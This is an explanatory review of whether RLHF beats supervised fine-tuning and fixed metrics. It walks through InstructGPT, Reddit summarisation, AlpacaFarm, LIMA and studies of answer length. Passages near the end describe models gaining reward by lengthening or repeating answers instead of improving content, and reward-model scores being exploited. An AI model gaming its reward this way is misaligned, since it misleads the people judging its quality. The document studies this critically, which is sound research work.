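# Does RLHF give better-aligned, more diverse and more robust outputs than training on fixed datasets and metrics?

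## What is RLHF, and what is it compared with?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. In its usual form for language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to agents playing Atari games. OpenAI used it to train models to summarise text in 2020, and to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions in 2022. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, made the method widely known.

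Surveys and textbooks often credit RLHF with outputs that fit human expectations better, vary more and are more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than those of models trained on fixed examples or fixed automatic scores. Testing that claim requires some care about what RLHF is compared with. RLHF starts from a model already trained on fixed examples, and it grew partly out of dissatisfaction with fixed scores, so this section describes those two methods first.

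### Learning from fixed answers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about a state governor, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Both outputs contain the right answer, but the further training changed the form. All training after pretraining is called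 post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with reference answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to make each reference answer more probable. For a prompt x and a reference answer y, SFT minimises

loss = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If training lifts the middle probability to 0.9, the product rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

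The loss doesn't account for whether another answer would have been as good or better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes this as a mismatch between the training objective and what people want. The loss can penalize an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms equally. It also rewards imitating poor demonstrations as well as good ones. And because the model only continues human text in training, its output can degrade in use as it continues from its own earlier tokens.

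Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) encountered this mismatch in the InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out answers, but the team trained them for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

### Scoring with a fixed metric

Researchers can also let a model write its own answer and score it with a formula, instead of training the model to imitate a reference answer. ROUGE, used mostly for summaries, and BLEU, used mostly for translations, count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output, while BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference.

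Metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE, can score a wrong summary above a correct one. If the reference is "The council rejected the plan", the output "The council approved the plan" shares four of its five words but reverses its meaning. "Councillors voted the proposal down" keeps the meaning but shares only one word. Real scores average over many texts and carry some information, but Stiennon and colleagues cite several studies that criticise ROUGE for correlating poorly with human judgements of summaries.

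Such metrics are most often used to evaluate a finished model, but they can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Researchers had trained summarisation models on ROUGE and translation models on BLEU in this way before RLHF was applied to language models.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the formula with a learned prediction of human preference. InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on about 13,000 prompts with reference answers. They then sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts and had contractors, from a team of about 40, rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of which answer a judge preferred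 are called preference data. These data are noisy because the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The next step fits a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts tokens swapped for one that outputs a number. To connect scores with noisy choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

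P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap and eventually moves B's score above A's.

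Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A high score means the model predicts that certain people would choose the answer, which may still be false or unhelpful. The InstructGPT paper describes its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

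In the last step the language model samples answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No reference answer is involved. The aim is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ SFT model)

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its probability under the SFT model. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and is now 20 times more likely than under the SFT model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the net score is 1.7. With β at 0.5 the penalty is 1.5 and the net score is only 0.5, so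 training favours the answer much less.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are meaningful. It also encourages exploration and discourages the model from producing only one kind of output.

The training objective for InstructGPT's main version also includes a term that rewards the model for keeping ordinary web text probable. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because RLHF had lowered scores on some public benchmarks, and they found that adding it made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

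RLHF still uses a fixed dataset. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and such a collection is as fixed as any set of demonstrations. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its supervised models. The answers the model learns from do change during RLHF. They are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained has just produced them, and the reward model can score them without new human judgments.

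### Best-of-N, DPO and RLVR

Other methods use some of the same parts as RLHF, which makes them useful as controls. Best-of-N sampling, for example, draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It doesn't change the language model's weights, but it requires extra computation on every request.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on the preference pairs. Because the RLHF objective has an exact mathematical solution, DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected answer, relative to the starting model.

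Like RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own sampled outputs, but it replaces human judgement with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The model usually receives a reward of 1 or 0. RLVR suits tasks with checkable results, but is little help with tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where quality is a matter of judgement.

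### Five different comparisons

"RLHF versus training on fixed data" can refer to at least five experiments, and they do not test the same thing.

| RLHF model compared with | What differs between the two |
|---|---|
| The base model | SFT, preference data and reinforcement learning, all at once |
| A model with SFT on demonstrations | Preference data and reinforcement learning |
| A model with SFT on public task datasets | The same, and also the kind of prompts and answers in the supervised data |
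| A model trained offline on the same preferences | On-policy sampling and, with DPO, the separate reward model |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed metric | Where the reward comes from |

Comparisons with the base model tend to show the largest gaps but reveal the least about what caused them. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Adding those examples involved no training, so a good part of the original gap came from GPT-3 not treating its prompt as a request. It is just as hard to tell what caused a change for the worse. If a chat model gives more uniform answers than its base model, the cause may be SFT, RLHF or both, and the only way to find out is to measure the model after SFT but before RLHF.

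SFT on demonstrations is a better baseline, particularly when the RLHF run started from the same SFT model, because the two models then differ only in the later training. But that training involves a lot of extra human labour in the form of rankings, so if RLHF wins, we can't tell whether the rankings or reinforcement learning made the difference. The SFT baseline sometimes uses preference data too. Ouyang and colleagues chose which version of their SFT model to keep by its reward-model score, which if anything made the baseline stronger.

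InstructGPT's advantage over models trained on public task datasets may have little to do with the training method. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Yet the project's own SFT model, trained without reinforcement learning, also did better than both. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mostly to coverage. Public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison is therefore good evidence for choosing training data that resemble the intended use, but weak evidence for RLHF over supervised learning.

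Testing whether reinforcement learning itself matters requires holding the preferences constant and changing how the model learns from them. Comparing RLHF with DPO on the same preference pairs does this, and best-of-N sampling with the same reward model offers another test. If RLHF still performs better, fresh sampling is probably part of the reason, while a tie would suggest that the gains come from the preference data. The comparison is fair only if both methods are well tuned. Lambert recalls that DPO produced no clearly influential models for several months after its publication, until practitioners found that it needed unusually low learning rates. An experiment from that period could easily have found DPO worse only because its learning rate was too high.

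RLHF can also be compared with reinforcement learning on a fixed metric such as ROUGE. Both methods train the model on rewards for its own samples, so a difference in results reflects what the reward measures. This comparison can support the claim that learned rewards beat fixed ones, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning beats SFT.

Lambert observes that people now commonly use "RLHF" to refer to several overlapping approaches. Tülu 3, which gave the concise answer about President Bush, was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then DPO on about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of RLVR. By the strict definition of RLHF, in which a learned reward model scores the model's own samples, none of the difference between the two answers about Bush comes from RLHF.

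### RLHF in late 2026

In 2022 RLHF was the central part of post-training, but the edition of Lambert's book dated 29 November 2026 treats it as one of several components. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training, which includes RLHF, mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks that a program can check, and most of the innovation now happens in this area.

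The order of the stages has changed as well. Training for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in early 2025, began with worked reasoning examples and continued with a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Its developers then filtered the resulting model's answers into a new SFT dataset of about 800,000 samples. Only a final round used learned reward models for general preferences, combined with checkable rewards. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models, then train a single student model on its own sampled answers with the specialists as teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists.

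Many reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, and notes that dropping the penalty leaves the model freer to explore. The summarisation work of 2020 had used the penalty to stop the model from settling into a single kind of answer.

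## Who claims these benefits, and on what grounds?

The claims come mostly from surveys and textbooks, which either cite earlier work or give general reasons why RLHF ought to do better. The cited work does not always measure the claimed benefit, and the general reasons often support collecting preference data, regardless of which training method uses it.

### The citations behind "more creative"

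*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), reports that some work has found language models trained with RLHF to be "more creative" and better aligned with people than models trained by supervised learning or by self-supervised learning, such as pretraining, where the text itself supplies the right answers. The February 2024 version of the survey cites the InstructGPT paper, a paper on pretraining and an essay for this finding, but none of them measures creativity.

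The InstructGPT paper used contractors' preferences between answers as its main metric. The contractors also rated each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, invented facts or gave harmful advice. None of the questions covered originality, though many prompts called for imaginative work, such as a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A contractor could prefer the more inventive of two bear stories, but the recorded preference doesn't show whether the winner was more inventive, better written or closer to the request.

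Sometimes only one of the two outputs is a story. In an example from the paper, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT produced a story about the frog. The main difference is that InstructGPT attempted the task, which SFT can also teach a model to do, though a reader might well call InstructGPT's output more creative.

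The second citation is to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), whose models did not go through RLHF. The team trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using automatic scores to mark undesirable text. A classifier scored toxicity, a detector counted pieces of personal information, and a style checker counted formatting errors in Python code. The best method was conditional training, in which each sentence or line of the training text carries a marker for a good or bad score, and the finished model generates text after the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its samples was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also measured the diversity of their models' samples, but diversity is different from creativity, and the result concerns pretraining.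 They mainly recommend bringing preferences into pretraining instead of leaving them to fine-tuning, the stage where RLHF takes place.

The third work is "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research", which Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. It is an essay on whether RLHF research has done more good than harm, and it reports no experiments.

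The supervised and self-supervised models in the comparison also pose problems. Ji and colleagues cite the papers that introduced BERT and GPT-3. BERT learns to fill in masked words and is rarely used to write text, and GPT-3 is a base model. Neither is an assistant trained by SFT on demonstrations, so even a real difference in creativity between these models and InstructGPT would not show that RLHF beats SFT.

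### Judging is easier than writing

The most common argument for RLHF is that people are better at judging behaviour than at demonstrating it or designing a reward by hand. Ji and colleagues call this the method's principal advantage. Many people can recognise a good wedding speech, for example, but could not write one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats an earlier description of suitable targets as intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The argument therefore favours RLHF over both fixed demonstrations and fixed metrics.

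The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) illustrates how preferences are collected with a user who asks how to live a more environmentally friendly life. The model suggests an electric car or bicycle, fewer possessions, life off the grid, or local farm produce. Annotators would struggle to agree on a numerical score for each suggestion, and would find it even harder to write the ideal answer, but they can rank the suggestions. In the example, local produce ranks above life off the grid.

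*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a more specific version, which it attributes to the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. They found that RLHF raised the model's scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they offered two explanations. Annotators differ less when they choose between answers than when they write their own. They can also judge answers that are better than any they could write, so their writing ability no longer limits the model. For example, a mediocre poet would give the model mediocre poems to imitate under SFT, but can still pick the better of two good poems when supplying preference data.

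The rise in Llama 2's scores was measured, but the explanations for it were not directly tested. The scores could also have risen because the model received more training and more human labour. A direct test would have the same annotators spend equal time writing answers and comparing them, then train one model on each dataset.

When comparing outputs, contractors who produced none of InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the contractors who produced it. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the choices contain a real signal. These figures don't show whether comparisons are more consistent than demonstrations, because nobody measured how much the contractors' written answers differed in quality.

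The argument also weakens as tasks get harder. Xiao and Zhu observe elsewhere in their book that even experts would struggle to find inconsistencies, subtle biases or missing points in an extremely long document without reviewing it exhaustively. Someone comparing two summaries of such a document faces much the same problem. Ji and colleagues also list tasks that people find hard to evaluate among the causes of misalignment.

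Even where judging is clearly easier, the argument supports collecting preferences but not any particular way of training on them. DPO trains on the same human choices without reinforcement learning, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends almost all of its analysis to DPO.

### Exploring beyond the dataset

A second argument concerns reinforcement learning itself. Xiao and Zhu argue that a model trained on its own samples can "venture beyond the annotated data set" and find good behaviour that is not apparent from the labelled data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, calls this exploration the primary benefit of reinforcement learning and adds that the model's own sampling determines which outputs receive feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, goes furthest, arguing that reinforcement learning could lead to superhuman performance because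 human examples no longer set the limit.

Exploration works only if the model sometimes produces the better answer. If the model samples 64 answers to a prompt, and a particularly good kind of answer has a probability of 1 in 10, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one sample will be of that kind. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to about 6%, so most sets of 64 contain no such answer to reinforce. Ji and colleagues make a related point about simulated tasks more complex than Atari games, where an untrained agent may rarely do anything meaningful enough for people to judge. This is one reason to start RLHF from a competent SFT model.

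The reward model must then give the better answer a higher score. But it may score an answer too low or too high if the answer is unlike any in its training comparisons. The KL penalty limits the harm from scores that are too high, but it also restricts how far the language model can explore.

Xiao and Zhu present the exploration argument without a measurement or a citation.

Exploration during training doesn't imply more varied outputs, though it is also the closest thing to a reason for expecting them. A model can try many answers during training and settle on one. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers at the expense of the rest, so even after a wide search, the model may well produce a narrower range of outputs than when it started.

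### Learning from bad answers

*RLHF Deciphered* also contrasts the two methods' update rules. SFT receives only positive examples, whereas reinforcement learning can also make an answer less likely. In the simplest case, the change that one answer y to a prompt x causes in the model's weights is proportional to

SFT: ∇ log π(y | x)

Reinforcement learning: (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable, R is the answer's reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. If three sampled answers score 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5, the average is 0.5 and their multipliers (R − b) are 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability up strongly, the second's up slightly and the third's down. In SFT every reference answer has a multiplier of 1.

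The ability to learn from bad examples distinguishes RLHF from SFT, but other methods, including DPO, have it too. Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments compared conditional training, which keeps undesirable text and labels it, with filtering, which discards the worst documents. Conditional training produced samples with less toxicity and personal information, though filtering did better on Python style. This is some evidence that bad examples are worth keeping, but it comes from small models trained without RLHF.

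### The case for robustness

The argument for robustness starts from a known weakness of imitation. A model that copies an expert is trained only on situations the expert encountered, and may perform badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ in source or kind from the training data. Xiao and Zhu similarly say that how well a language model generalises after SFT depends on the diversity and quality of the dataset. They present preference training as a way to generalise further.

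RLHF gives the model feedback on its own mistakes, which the demonstrations may never contain. But the prompts still come from a fixed collection. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers. RLHF doesn't make the model more familiar with kinds of requests missing from that collection. Xiao and Zhu also raise the possibility that a model gets most of its out-of-distribution ability from pretraining on large and varied text, in which case the choice of fine-tuning method may matter less.

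As evidence, the InstructGPT paper gives examples of the model following instructions in French and answering questions about code, both of which were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues did not track these abilities quantitatively, and they picked the prompts to illustrate particular behaviours. They compared the model with GPT-3, so the examples don't show how much RLHF contributed beyond SFT.

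Other sources cited for robustness support slightly different claims. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a finding that reinforcement learning generalises more reliably than SFT on written-out reasoning. This covers reinforcement learning with any reward, including a program that checks answers, and a result obtained with such a program may not hold for a learned reward model, which can be wrong. Some general accounts also credit RLHF with making reinforcement learning agents more robust and better at exploring, citing a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues, "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". That paper studied language-model assistants. Its robustness experiments tested whether the reward model's scores remain trustworthy as training pushes the assistant to score higher, which is a different question from how an assistant behaves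 on unfamiliar requests.

### Six testable claims

The claims are easier to tell apart when each is stated so that an experiment could contradict it. One can hold while another fails. For example, a model that gives everybody the same well-liked answer satisfies the claim about preference but not the one about diversity. Diversity has two forms. Per-input diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ, and across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ.

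| Claim | Reason usually given | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the outputs of RLHF models | Judging is easier than writing | Blind comparisons with an SFT model built on the same base model |
| A learned reward beats a fixed metric | People recognise qualities that formulas miss | Training the same model on each reward, with people judging the results |
| RLHF outputs vary more | The model explores during training | Per-input and across-input diversity, measured before and after RLHF |
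| RLHF outputs are more creative | Earlier work is said to have found it | Ratings of originality as well as quality, on the same tasks |
| Quality holds up on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | The model depends less on fixed examples | The loss of quality on such inputs, for RLHF and SFT models alike |
| Sampling finds good answers that the data lack | The model explores during training | Training on fresh samples against training on a fixed set, with the same preferences |

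## Do people prefer RLHF answers to those of supervised models?

In the best-known tests, human judges preferred the answers of RLHF models to those of the supervised models they started from. These tests date from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since replaced the models involved, but the tests still matter because people did the judging and the researchers also measured the supervised stage on its own. Two findings from 2023 complicate the result: a small, carefully chosen supervised dataset can work surprisingly well, and RLHF tends to lengthen answers, which judges often like.

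### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 long Reddit posts that ended with the user's own short summary, and trained SFT models to imitate those summaries. They then applied RLHF to the models, using the choices of labellers they had trained to judge summaries. In the final test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the users' own.

The labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. They preferred those of an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters about 70% of the time.

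When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities, the RLHF models' largest advantage was in covering the important information. For example, one post in the dataset comes from a 20-year-old man who wants tips for a date at the beach. The SFT model's summary covered the date, the beach, how recently the two had met and his questions about what to bring and do. The RLHF model's summary left out how recently they had met, but included that this was his first ever date, that they would cycle there and that he was nervous and excited. Overall, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries received a perfect score 45% of the time, against 20% for those of the SFT model of the same size and 23% for those written by Reddit users.

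It is easier to cover more in a longer summary, and the RLHF models wrote longer ones. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They used it to estimate what the labellers would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. With this adjustment, the larger RLHF model's preference rate fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the SFT model.

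The team also tried the models on news articles, without any further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
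| The news sites' own summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| The article's first three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

All the models here have 6.7 billion parameters. On news, the model trained with SFT on Reddit posts scored slightly lower than the base model. The model trained with RLHF on Reddit posts scored nearly as high as the one trained with SFT on news, with much shorter summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's ratings rose with every extra 100 characters. By those estimates, the RLHF model's additional 48 characters would account for between a fifth and a half of its lead over the Reddit SFT model.

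The last two rows of the table show that copying an article's first three sentences beat the news site's summaries, which models usually learn to imitate. The researchers looked at 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the site's summary omitted a key point, perhaps because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information missing from the article. SFT on these summaries trains a model to reproduce such faults.

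The Reddit experiment has a similar problem, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to RLHF. The SFT models learned from what Reddit users wrote. The RLHF models also learned from labellers who were given written instructions, regular feedback and a chat room where they could question the researchers. Labellers with the same training then judged the results. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to have labellers spend as long writing demonstrations for an SFT baseline.

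### InstructGPT and its supervised stage

The InstructGPT project extended the comparison from summaries to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model had a 73.4% (±2 points) win rate over their own SFT model of the same size. This figure is more useful here than their headline 85% win rate over GPT-3, which mixes the effects of SFT and RLHF.

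The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. The contractors' standards also changed slightly, from prioritizing helpfulness when they produced the training data to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The result therefore reflects more than a model learning to satisfy one fixed set of instructions, though the same contractors produced the training data and judged the outputs.

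To find out whether the model had merely learned those contractors' tastes, the team recruited a second group who had produced no training data. This group ranked the models similarly. The team also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so preferences carried over well from one contractor to another. But the newly recruited contractors came from the same hiring agencies, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the contractors as mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. These tests don't show which answers the wider public or the customers who wrote the prompts would have preferred.

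The project also suggests how much a better fixed dataset can achieve. The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public tasks, won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the project's SFT model. The SFT model was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations of the kind of help customers wanted, while the FLAN and T0 models were trained on roughly a million examples of standard language tasks. The SFT model's margin over them was nearly as large as the margin RLHF then achieved over SFT.

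RLHF also had a drawback that the contractors' preferences didn't reflect. Even with the extra training on web text, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and on French-to-English translation.

Training the largest RLHF model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for its SFT baseline. Both are small next to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, so OpenAI needed relatively little extra compute for the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

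### A repeat with an open model

OpenAI's models and most of its data were private, so outsiders could not easily check these results. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, using LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of this SFT model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used their preferences to train further models in several ways.

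Crowdworkers compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 805 instructions. The instructions ranged from requests for toy recommendations to a question about what would have happened if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code.

| Model | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
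| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT with best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7% |
| SFT, then RLHF | 55.1% |

SFT improved on the base model by 38 points, and RLHF added another 11. Training on more supervised data of the same kind did not produce that second gain, and neither did imitating the answers that crowdworkers had preferred. Best-of-N sampling achieved over half of RLHF's 11-point gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from what the reward model had learned. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so RLHF's lead over best-of-1024 is fairly modest.

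RLHF again made the answers longer, raising the average from the SFT model's 278 characters to 637. The paper gives the second figure in tokens but must mean characters, since the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens. In one example, asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. The RLHF model produced a numbered list with a sentence or two about each cause. Some people would find the longer answer more helpful, and others would find it padded.

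Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers tended to favour longer answers. This probably explains why the study's 7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, which had been asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a separate test with automated judges and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the smaller model won 44%.

The study also used fairly simple instructions that each called for a single reply, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or specialist work.

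### How far a thousand good examples can go

If SFT accounts for most of the improvement in a model's answers, a better supervised dataset might remove the need for RLHF. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on just 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from online communities, including highly rated Stack Exchange answers, wikiHow articles and stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote most of the others themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

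Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or declared a tie in 65% of cases against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF, and Claude through a variant in which an AI system supplied much of the feedback.

From this, Zhou and colleagues argue for the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough. Some of their other experiments support this. In one, adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in extended conversations from 45% to 76%.

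LIMA is strong evidence that a model doesn't need RLHF to be a good assistant. It is weaker evidence about whether RLHF improves on SFT, because the models it compared differed in base model, size and training data. LIMA might have beaten text-davinci-003 because LLaMA 65B was a better starting point. Applying RLHF to LIMA and asking people which version they prefer would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't do this. InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm did run that kind of test on their own SFT models, and people preferred the RLHF version in both.

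The percentages also look more favourable than they are because they count ties as successes. Crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. Members of the research team also supplied 230 of the 300 test prompts. A different group of colleagues wrote the training examples, but the paper acknowledges that the two groups had significant contact and came to share some assumptions.

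One of LIMA's comparisons does hold the base model constant. It compares LIMA with a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Crowdworkers generally preferred LIMA, which was trained on 52 times less data. So models trained on fixed datasets can vary widely in quality, and a study that uses a mediocre dataset for its SFT baseline will make RLHF look better than it should.

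Zhou and colleagues mention two drawbacks of their approach. Writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### Longer answers

Both the summarisation study and AlpacaFarm found that RLHF lengthened outputs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement was due to length alone. They applied RLHF to SFT versions of LLaMA 7B, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, the Stack Exchange dataset contains preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

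The researchers grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared the SFT and RLHF models' rewards within each band. If RLHF had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, rewards should have risen by about as much within the bands as overall. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 between answers of similar length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

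reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct or even on topic. Training on this reward still produced almost the same win rates over SFT as ordinary RLHF.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of the reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
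|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

These results suggest that a win rate of around 60% over SFT is, alone, poor evidence that a reward model has learned what makes an answer good. But they don't quite show that judges simply choose the longer answer. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens but did worse than those from the model trained on the length formula, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. A model can reach a length target by repeating itself, but repetition takes it far from the SFT model, so adding relevant detail may incur a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, the win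 rate of the model trained only on length fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

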